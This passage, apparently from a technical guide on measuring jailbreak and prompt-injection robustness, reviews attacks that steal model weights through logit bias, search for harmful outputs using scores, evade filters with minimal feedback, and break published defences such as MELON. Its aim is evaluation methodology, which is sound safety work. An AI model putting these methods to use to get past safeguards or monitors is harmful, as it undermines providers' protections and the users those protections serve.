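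Hayase and colleagues used this combination to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Their goal was stricter than that of an ordinary jailbreak, because the model had to produce an exact harmful string. They tried 574 strings with a spending cap of $1 each, and the whole experiment cost $80. They succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents each. For about 28% of the strings, a well-chosen starting prompt was enough without any search.

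Their tests on open models show how much the scores contributed. When they used one version of the Vicuna model as a surrogate to prepare attacks, then transferred them to a smaller version without querying it, none of the attacks produced the exact string. When they used the same surrogate but could also query the target for scores, 38.8% succeeded.

OpenAI had already made this kind of search require more tokens. Until around September 2023, users could get log-probabilities for text in the prompt, so they could score a whole target string in one request. After OpenAI removed this feature, Hayase and colleagues had to reconstruct the score one token at a time. By their formula, scoring a target of t tokens after a prompt of p tokens took pt + t(t + 1)/2 tokens in total. If the prompt and target are 20 tokens each, the total is 610, compared with about 40 in a single request.

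Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the same two options to recover part of the model itself. A language model's last layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix of weights to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Each prompt's complete list of logits is therefore a combination of the matrix's h columns. Because the vocabulary is much larger than h, someone who collects more than h of these lists can find h by counting how many are linearly independent. The lists also reveal the matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation.

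If each query returns four new logits, a complete list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. This was practical because the queries were short and cheap. The table lists the costs for four OpenAI models, which the team attacked with the company's permission. The two costs marked as estimates are for attacks the team did not carry out.

| Model | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the last layer |
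|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning this one layer. But an attacker with only black-box access could obtain some of the weights, so the boundary between black-box and white-box access depends partly on the interface.

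They also measured how restricting the interface would change the number of queries needed. With logit bias and the top five log-probabilities, their best attack needed 0.25 queries per logit. With logit bias alone, it needed 3.7, about 15 times as many. Every version of the attack needed logit bias, so removing that option would have stopped them all. Describing this interface only as returning "log-probabilities of the top five tokens" would have badly understated what it revealed, so a specification should list which options an attacker can use together.

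OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. From March 2024, logit bias no longer affected which tokens appeared in OpenAI's list of log-probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that this made the earlier score-guided attacks ineffective. Hayase and colleagues agree that their own technique had become obsolete on OpenAI's models, but say that a much more expensive search could still recover the log-probabilities as of May 2024. An attack that was cheap in February could therefore be impractical on the same model by April, so a test report needs to include the date and the interface version.

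The change mattered less for ordinary jailbreaks. The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues only has to track one token at the start of the reply, and it reached a 100% success rate on GPT-4o without logit bias. Claude models exposed no log-probabilities, so the team used pre-filling or transferred an attack from GPT-4 Turbo. They again report 100%, though the judge gave many false positives on Claude 2.1.

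### What interfaces return now

As of November 2026, OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* still lists options to request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position and to set a logit bias between −100 and 100, but support varies by model.

The newest models have tighter restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave log-probabilities and the temperature setting out of their requests unless they turn the model's reasoning off. They can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so an outside attacker gets no log-probabilities from those two.

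A tester who turns off Terra's reasoning to get log-probabilities is no longer testing the model at its default setting of medium reasoning effort. If the attack then succeeds more often, the log-probabilities may have helped, or the model may be easier to attack without reasoning. To tell which, the tester would also have to run a text-only attack with reasoning off.

Anthropic exposes less. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, lists log-probabilities and logit bias as "Ignored". A request for log-probabilities therefore returns none but causes no error, so testers should check the replies for them. On Claude 4.7 and later models, setting the temperature below 1 causes an error, so an attacker can't lower it to make the text feedback less random.

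With the most restricted of these models, an outside attacker would realistically get only text from each query. A test that uses log-probabilities would need the provider's cooperation.

Filters can also return different amounts of information. OpenAI's interface can report that a filter removed content, in which case the attacker learns only that something triggered it. A developer can also request OpenAI's moderation results, which include a score for each category of harm. Users of the developer's product may see none of this.

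Hayase and colleagues used such scores to attack an earlier OpenAI moderation model. About 34% of their harmful strings passed unflagged before the attack. After 2,000 requests guided by the scores, they found one piece of added text that let 99.2% of 554 new strings through.

Hiding the scores makes this kind of search much harder but not impossible. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, reports attacks that defeated two deployed filters when each query returned only one bit. The attacks took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries, sent from accounts exempt from bans.

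## Choosing how many queries and attempts to allow

The attackers who beat those two filters made up for poor feedback by sending hundreds of thousands of queries. Someone with an ordinary account couldn't send nearly that many, so a tester has to decide how many queries the attacker may send. The tester also has to decide how many of those queries count as finished attacks.

An attacker who sends 200 prewritten attacks and ignores the replies makes 200 attempts and no search queries. Many papers would give this attacker the same budget of "200 queries" as the account holder, who makes only one attempt.

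The two counts are hardest to separate when a tester scores every query and stops at the first success. Each query is then also an attempt, and the result is the success rate within k attempts, where k is the budget. That rate can be far higher than the chance that the winning attack works again. Suppose the model's replies vary at random, and each input has a 5% chance of drawing a harmful one. After 200 inputs the attacker has almost certainly succeeded, so the test records a success, but the winning input still has only a 5% chance of working in a new conversation. Testers who want to know whether an attack is reliable should send the winning input several more times and report that rate too.

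### From no queries to a few

An attacker with no queries has to rely on transfer, and success depends heavily on the surrogate (the model used to prepare the attack) and on how the attack is prepared. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, prepared GCG, a gradient-based attack, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and used it on other models. It succeeded on 92.3% of AdvBench requests against Vicuna-13B, but on only 1.4% against Llama-2-13B-Chat, a larger version of the surrogate. With GCG's recommended settings, which include preparing the attack on several models at once, the rate against Llama-2 rose to 32.1%. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect weak preparation more than a robust target.

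Lin and colleagues' own attack changes the request one word at a time, using BERT as the surrogate to choose each change. Judging by the published algorithm, the attacker uses the target's replies only to decide when to stop, so what the paper calls queries are attempts. With a limit of 20 rounds, the attack succeeded on all 520 requests against Llama-2-13B-Chat, after an average of 2.9 queries.

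They also tested a "one-query" version, in which the attacker sends a single input. This amounts to no search queries and one attempt, as in Na and colleagues' hard black-box setting. The one-query version succeeded on 378 of the 520 requests (72.69%).

The one-query version had more preparation, with seven rounds of changes on the surrogate before the attacker sent anything, so the gap of 27 percentage points doesn't measure the value of extra attempts. Without those rounds, a single attempt would probably have done worse. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an average of 2.9 attempts would imply a chance of 1/2.9, or about 34%. This is only a rough estimate, because the input changes between attempts, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often the first attempt worked in the original version.

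The extra preparation is fair if the aim is to find the best attack for each setting, because a single-message attacker can prepare for as long as they like. To isolate the effect of extra attempts, a tester would also need to run the attack with the same seven rounds of preparation and then allow more than one attempt.

The scoring was lenient in both versions. A reply counted as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. On GPT-4, the attack's success rate was 97.7% under this rule but 63.6% when another model also had to judge the reply harmful.

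Average query counts can also be hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues list an average of 8.4 for PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts after reading the target's replies. PAIR had a limit of 50 rounds and failed on 43.8% of the requests. If each failed run had used all 50 rounds, the failures alone would have brought the average to about 22, so the 8.4 presumably excludes them. GCG's average of 495.4, with a limit of 500, seems to include failures. GCG also searches on the surrogate, so most of its "queries" probably never reached the target.

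### One attempt against 240

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the preparation method the same and changing the number of attempts. It used 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing jailbreaks. For each request, a language model wrote 240 prompts, 16 in each of 15 rounds. A surrogate scored each prompt by how likely the prompt made a reply that opened with agreement, and these scores guided the next round.

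In one-shot transfer, the attacker sends the target only the prompt that did best on the surrogate. In multi-shot transfer, the attacker sends all 240 prompts. The two settings differ in the number of attempts, but neither uses search queries, because the target's replies don't guide the search.

| Target | One attempt, Llama-2 surrogate | All prompts, Llama-2 surrogate | All prompts, three surrogates |
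|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 94% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 62% | 64% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 6% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 10% | 36% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The extra attempts nearly tripled the success rate on GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they made the attack succeed on only three more of the 50 requests, and preparing the attack on three surrogates added another 13. Cygnet, which has a strict safety filter, blocked almost everything.

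The drop on o1-preview, from five requests to three, is most likely due to chance, because o1-preview didn't allow a temperature of zero and the same prompt could get different replies. The full set of prompts should include the one that did best on the surrogate, so sending all of them can't lower the underlying chance of success.

The count of 240 also leaves out repeats of blocked prompts. The filters on o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro were inconsistent, so Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated a blocked prompt three times before accepting the refusal. A provider that limits or monitors messages would count every repeat.

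More queries help only if the attack can use them. PAIR normally runs for three rounds. Sabbaghi and colleagues extended it to 15 against Llama-2-7B, but only two of its successes (11%) came after the third round. They found that PAIR tends to drift away from the harmful request after a few refusals. Their own attack, which could read the target's log-probabilities in this experiment, made 37% of its successes after the third round. A tester who had tried only PAIR might have concluded that three rounds were enough. A small budget can also make an attack look weaker than it is, as Na and colleagues' cap of ten queries may have done to rival attacks designed to use more.

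### How success adds up over attempts

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$S_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With p at 2%, the chance of success within 50 attempts is 64%.

The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful. Even if the model never gives a harmful reply, the judge will record at least one false success in 33% of runs of 20 attempts and 98% of runs of 200. A judge accurate enough for single attempts can therefore be useless for long runs. For this reason, Sabbaghi and colleagues checked all their apparent jailbreaks by hand.

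Test cases also differ in difficulty. If there are n cases, and case i has a chance p_i per attempt, the expected success rate within k attempts is

$$S_k = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

where p̄ is the average of the p_i. The inequality holds because (1 − p)^k, drawn as a curve against p, bends upwards. The average height of several points on such a curve is at least the height of the curve at their average p. The average chance of failing every time is therefore at least (1 − p̄)^k, and the success rate is at most what the simple formula gives.

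For example, suppose half the cases are impossible to break and the other half have a 20% chance of breaking per attempt. The average chance per attempt is 10%, so the simple formula predicts 65% success within ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, because extra attempts don't help with the impossible cases and are often unnecessary for the others.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly change the measured success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, on a benchmark by the AI security firm Gray Swan. If every case had a 4.7% chance per attempt, the rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

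A simple alternative fits much better. Suppose 63% of the cases are breakable, each with a 7.5% chance per attempt, and nobody can break the rest. The expected rates are then

$$0.63 \times 0.075 \approx 4.7\%$$

$$0.63 \times (1-0.925^{10}) \approx 34.1\%$$

$$0.63 \times (1-0.925^{100}) \approx 63.0\%$$

The other 37% may still be breakable, because the fit is just as good if 59% of the cases have a 7.9% chance of being broken per attempt and the other 41% have a 0.1% chance.

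| Attempts | Reported | Every case at 4.7% | 63% at 7.5%, the rest at 0% | 59% at 7.9%, the rest at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | Not reported | 100% | 63.0% | 84.9% |

The last two columns are almost identical up to 100 attempts but differ by 22 percentage points at 1,000. A tester who wants to know what happens at 1,000 attempts has to run far more than 100, at least on the cases where no attack has succeeded yet.

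All these calculations assume independent attempts. The success rate can be higher than the simple formula gives if the attacker learns from each reply, since later attempts may have better chances, or works through a fixed list without repeating anything. If two of 40 attacks on a list work, 15 different attacks chosen at random will include at least one of them 62% of the time, compared with 54% for 15 independent attempts with a 5% chance each. Sending the same input repeatedly to a model that always gives the same reply doesn't increase the chance of success.

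### What the developers report

Developers publish some of these figures in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. The meaning of k and the choice of attacks vary between cards.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports attack success rates at k = 1, 10 and 100 attempts on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. People refined the attacks against leading models in a contest, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several models. The model's system card gives one set of results for indirect prompt injection and another that adds direct prompt injection and jailbreaks. The Decoder doesn't specify which set its figures come from.

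By the time of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had retired that benchmark because its models were getting perfect or near-perfect scores. The replacement has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again chosen because they transferred well between models. Anthropic reports results for up to 15 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given in the text | 2.6% |
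| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given in the text | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Not given in the text | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Not given in the text | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given in the text | 43.9% |

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 63% for Opus 4.5 are not comparable, because the scenarios, the attacks and the number of attempts all differ. Within the new benchmark, the comparison between developers also depends on the number of attempts, k. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5 with one attempt and ten times with 15 attempts.

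Anthropic measured all these rates, including those for OpenAI's models. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have had some. This difference probably didn't favour Claude. Choosing attacks that transfer well raises the success rate compared with a random collection, but a fixed collection leaves out attackers who adapt to the model they are attacking.

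Luna was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests but the least robust in Anthropic's. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI counted single attempts by its own automated attacker, while Anthropic's 15-attempt figures were based on attacks from a human contest. Either difference could explain the reversal.

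OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts attempts for jailbreaks and queries for indirect prompt injection. A jailbreak attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it resists all of them. Each attempt is a conversation in which the attacker reads the replies and changes strategy, so one attempt can contain many queries. For indirect prompt injection, OpenAI reports the model's average success per query, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attacker's average success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

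The results for each case are needed to convert that 0.21% into the exact share of cases that break at least once in 15 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the share is between 0.21% and 3.1%. It is 0.21% if a few cases always break and the rest never do, and 3.1% if all cases are equally likely to break. Publishing the number of successes and attempts for each case would let readers narrow the range.

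Anthropic's other tests of Opus 5 show how different results with the same average can be. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and the browser test used attacks by professional testers. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if all chances were equal |
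|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

The coding and computer-use tests have almost the same attack success rate per attempt, but the attacker broke 33% of the coding scenarios and only 7% of the computer-use scenarios. All 15 or so successes in the computer-use test came from one scenario. The other 13 scenarios withstood 200 attempts each, but they may still be breakable. A scenario with a 1.5% chance of breaking per attempt will withstand 200 independent attempts about 5% of the time.

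The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. With so few successes, chance could easily explain both changes.

The meaning of "200 attempts" has also changed between cards. In the coding test for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports a 10.0% success rate for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts to refine its attack. For Opus 5, Anthropic used an attacker that had already practised on the same scenarios against earlier models, and it broke 32.5% of them. Because this attacker had more preparation, the higher figure doesn't show that Opus 5 is less robust than Opus 4.5. Against the same attacker, Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 5, with 23 of 40 scenarios (57.5%) broken.

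### Matching the numbers to the attacker

The success rate within k attempts suits an attacker who keeps trying against one target. Someone who emails hidden instructions to a company's AI assistant might manage a few attempts before anyone notices. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. A tester who isn't sure how many attempts to allow can run 100 and report the success rates within 1, 10 and 100, which takes no more attempts than reporting only the rate within 100.

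The rate per attempt matters more when one attack reaches many targets. An attacker can put hidden instructions on a public web page and wait for AI agents to read them. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 20 will obey. The benchmark average gives only a rough estimate here, since a particular text may work much more or less often than average.

Tests for some attackers should allow many queries but very few attempts. Suppose a criminal who wants to attack a company's assistant can open an account for the same product. They can practise on that account, where nobody else sees the failures, and then send the victim one attack. A test for this attacker might allow 5,000 queries and one attempt. If the tester instead allowed 5,000 attempts against the victim, the success rate would describe an attacker who could fail thousands of times where the company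 could see it.

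## Choosing what the attacker knows about the target and its defences

A criminal who practises on their own account learns which messages work. After thousands of replies, they may also have a rough idea of how the product's defences behave, even if the company has published nothing about them. An attacker with few queries can learn far less, so what the testers tell them at the start matters more.

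### Three grades of knowledge

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A defence-unaware attacker prepares jailbreaks for the bare model and doesn't know that anything protects it. A defence-aware attacker knows that something alters prompts before the model reads them, but not how. A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule and can prepare attacks against the whole system.

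Their own defence inserts punctuation marks at chosen positions in the user's prompt to break up patterns that jailbreaks rely on. The rule is fixed, so an attacker who knows it could work out exactly what text the model will receive, while one who doesn't would only notice that prompts that worked elsewhere fail here.

Reš and colleagues tried 22 types of jailbreak on 33 open models. Their defence lowered the most common score from 10 to 2, on a scale from 0 (no compliance) to 10 (full compliance with the harmful request). They prepared all the attacks without reference to the defence, so the result covers only the unaware attacker. They acknowledge this and claim no robustness against a defence-aware attacker, which they call realistic but did not test. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence for systems that look up documents before answering, states the same limit.

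These grades were in use before chatbots. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of manipulated images against "zero-knowledge", "limited-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge" attackers. One detector caught 98.5% of the manipulated digits made by an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm against the classifier with the detector built in, it succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger.

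That perfect-knowledge attacker had the detector's parameters, so the test was white-box. But knowledge of a defence and access to a model are separate entries on the form. An attacker who knows every detail of the punctuation rule may still have only black-box access to the chatbot behind it.

An informed attacker can ignore what they know, so each grade of knowledge includes the ones below it, as levels of access do. Carlini and Wagner use this to save work. If an unaware attack succeeds, better-informed attackers can succeed too, and if the perfect-knowledge attack fails, so will the others. The middle grade is therefore worth testing only when the unaware attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. Drawing conclusions from a failed perfect-knowledge attack is less safe than drawing them from a successful unaware one, because the failed attack may just have been badly designed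 by the tester.

Papers use "static" and "adaptive" in different ways. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) uses "static" for an attacker who doesn't know the defence and "adaptive" for one who does. More often, a static attack is one from a fixed set, and an adaptive attack is one modified to counter a particular target or defence. An attacker can adapt to a target's replies without knowing that it has a defence.

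### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

In the best-known experiments on this subject, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Three add or optimise instructions in the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate filters, and two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

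The team used four families of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompt-based defence against jailbreaks, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning also succeeded every time against two of the defences that rely on training.

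They used search on 80 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo. The table gives the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack template first, then the rate for a search of up to 800 queries. MetaSecAlign is itself a defence, because it is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist prompt injection. The Protect AI row leaves out tasks that the detector happened to make impossible.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | MetaSecAlign |
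|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
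| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

Spotlighting marks off the trusted text for the model, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for these two defences as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered even the template's success rate only from 30% to 28%. On GPT-5 Mini, search reached 47% and 69% against the two defences, well short of 95%. They conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini search succeeded far less often with Spotlighting than without it. Part of that gap may be luck, since the search varies a lot from run to run.

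For MetaSecAlign alone, the figure rose from the 2% its developers reported to 96%. The team measured a starting figure of 5% when it ran the template itself.

Most of the rise in these success rates must come from the better attack and the extra effort rather than from knowing the defence. In the first row, where there was no added defence to know about, search still raised the success rate from 0% to 75% on GPT-5 Mini and from 30% to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search can try hundreds of texts, whereas the template is a single prewritten one.

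The attack families also had different information about the defences. The reinforcement learning attack used each defence's paper, while the human attackers did not know of any defence, so a higher success rate for one family could reflect the method, the effort or the information.

More than 500 people took part in the human contest, for prizes totalling $20,000. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The people were the least informed attackers and collectively did best, but up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, compared with one run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in about 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues still recommend giving human testers the details of any defence.

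Newer models resist attacks better, though far from perfectly. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. That attacker could also keep a database of strategies. Adding each successful attack to it during the test helped the attacker in later test cases, so testers should specify whether the attacker can use what it learned in earlier cases.

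### The MELON comparison

One pair of results in Nasr and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of what the attacker knows. MELON, a defence for AI agents, runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a neutral request to summarise in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON treats planted text as the cause.

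The search succeeded in 76% of 80 cases on Llama-3.3-70B when the attacking model had no information about MELON. By chance, it found texts that affected the agent only in the normal run. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and implementation, the attacking model quickly found a way to exploit the difference between the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The same model's other results help put this in proportion.

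| Attack on Llama-3.3-70B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed template, MELON in place | 23% |
| Search without knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Search with full knowledge of MELON | 95% |
| Search, no defence | 100% |

Changing the attack and the effort added 53 percentage points, and knowledge added another 19. These gains may depend on the order of the changes, since the template might have gained more or less from the same knowledge. The table also shows that the choice of attacker changes the verdict on the defence, as MELON appears to prevent 24% of attacks from the uninformed search but prevents only 5% from the informed one.

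The comparison covers one model, and running each search again could give somewhat different figures. Nasr and colleagues don't report a separate query budget for the uninformed search, so a difference in effort could explain some of the gap.

### Changing the knowledge and nothing else

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, ran a stricter test in which they used nine fixed jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests and changed only how the attacker chose among them.

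Their defence acts on the first token of the reply. For each of the 100 most likely first tokens v, they made the model continue from v many times and measured h(v), the share of continuations that a judge marked as harmful. If π(v) is the probability that the model starts with v, the overall risk is

$$R = \sum_v \pi(v)\,h(v)$$

The defence then lowers the logit ℓ(v) of each token according to its risk:

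$$\ell'(v) = \ell(v) - 32\,h(v)$$

Suppose one opening leads to harm 90% of the time and another 10%. Their penalties are 28.8 and 3.2, and the difference of 25.6 multiplies the odds in favour of the safer opening by e^25.6, or about 130 billion. The defended model will therefore nearly always produce a safe opening if a reasonably likely one exists. A jailbreak keeps working if it leaves few safe openings, but it can look strong and then fail if it just makes one harmful opening very likely.

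The uninformed attacker chose the jailbreak with the highest risk before the defence, and the informed attacker chose the one with the highest risk after it. Both had the same jailbreaks and measurements. The figures below are the average risk with the defence in place.

| Target | Uninformed choice | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 56.5% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 47.8% | 63.8% |
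| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 3.7% | 4.4% |

On Gemma 3, an attacker who knew about the defence gained 30 percentage points in success rate by choosing a different existing attack. That attack was slightly worse than the uninformed choice against the undefended model, at 91.3% compared with 97.1%, so a tester who picks the strongest attack before switching on the defence may pick the wrong one.

The attacker's knowledge hardly helped against Qwen 3.8, probably because there was little to exploit. Even under the strongest jailbreak for each request, only about 40% of Qwen's openings were high-risk, compared with 93% of Gemma 3's.

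This attacker needs logits, control over the first token and up to 10,000 replies per prompt, far more than a text-only attacker gets. Zhou and Wang also built the defence as a measuring tool, not for deployment. The experiment shows that knowledge alone can matter a great deal, but the effect may be much larger or smaller for a chatbot with an ordinary filter.

Informed attackers can know different amounts about a defence. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that Uber uses to keep its AI agents to their intended tasks. They had six language models attack it with three levels of information: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, or the exact list of requests the filter allows. Knowing the exact model gave no advantage to attackers who already knew about the filter. The list helped most, but the filter still blocked more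 than 85% of attacks by the strongest attacker, and at least 90% in all other conditions.

The experiment had no attacker who was unaware of the filter, so it can't show how much it helps to learn that the filter exists. The attacking models also refused to write 17% to 71% of the opening attacks, and a more willing attacker might have done better. Pal and colleagues think a leak of the list is unlikely to matter much in practice, but an attacker could guess much of such a list from what the product does.

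Attackers who know a defence may also differ in whether they can learn from its replies. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for medical AI systems on 100 exam questions. Against a single model, three attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded 5% to 14% of the time. Two versions of an attack that rewrote its text up to five times based on the answers succeeded 29% and 35% of the time.

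The raw rates exaggerate the difference because the rewriting attacks were already stronger without the defence. They succeeded 54% and 84% of the time, compared with 21% to 49% for the attacks built on knowledge. With the defence, the attacks built on knowledge kept 19% to 29% of their undefended success rates, and the rewriting attacks kept 42% to 54%. Feedback therefore still seems to have helped more than knowledge here. An attacker with both might do better than an attacker with only one.

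Some knowledge gives the attacker no advantage. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calculates that, in its small set of scenarios, an attacker who knew each scenario's category and chose the best wording for that category would do no better than one who used the same wording throughout.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a system's whole design and that only a key is secret. This is the modern version of a principle from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and "should be able to be stolen by the enemy without ..." (translation quoted in Park and Park, 2026, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*). Many people have to know a design and replacing it is slow, whereas an army can change a key overnight.

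Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply this to machine learning, including black-box settings. They see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence, and call a defence's success against them a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper included such attackers to show that some detectors failed even against them. According to the 2019 guide, Carlini and Wagner came to regret not making that purpose explicit, and asked others to stop citing the paper in support of such tests.

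Some defences are meant to rely on a secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows if the secret works like a key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), for example, proposes a detector of manipulated images with settings that the vendor can change, so that an attack prepared against one customer's version should fail against another's. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues say that such a secret is legitimate only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries.

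By this standard, the informed attacker in the MELON comparison may have known slightly too much. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker should know that MELON runs the agent twice, because that is its design, but not the wording of the neutral request, which a company could treat as a key and change often. Nasr and colleagues report only the two extremes, so such an attacker's success rate could be anywhere between 76% and 95%, or slightly outside that range by chance.

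Another possible secret is a fresh random change that the defence makes to every input. This meets both conditions because there is nothing lasting to steal. But Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that randomness can make a deployed defence less secure than a fixed version of it. If an attacker can retry, an input that the fixed version would block every time may eventually get past the random one.

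Park and Park use game theory to make a different argument against secrecy. In their model, hackers choose which systems to examine, and closed systems cost more to examine than open ones. Malicious hackers usually gain more from finding a flaw than well-meaning ones, so they are more willing to accept that cost. With enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The result assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost, and the proof doesn't carry over directly if everyone faces even a small cost.

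This argument is about whether to publish a design, and it doesn't settle which attacker to test. Park and Park accept that secrecy can hinder an attacker. A test with an unaware attacker may correctly predict what happens while the defence stays secret, but nobody knows how long that will be. Running the same attack with and without a description of the defence is more useful than either test alone, because the difference in results estimates how much protection the company would lose if the design became known. Once a defence's paper is public, as MELON's is, it makes little sense to rely on the protection that came from secrecy.

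### Can a system prompt stay secret?

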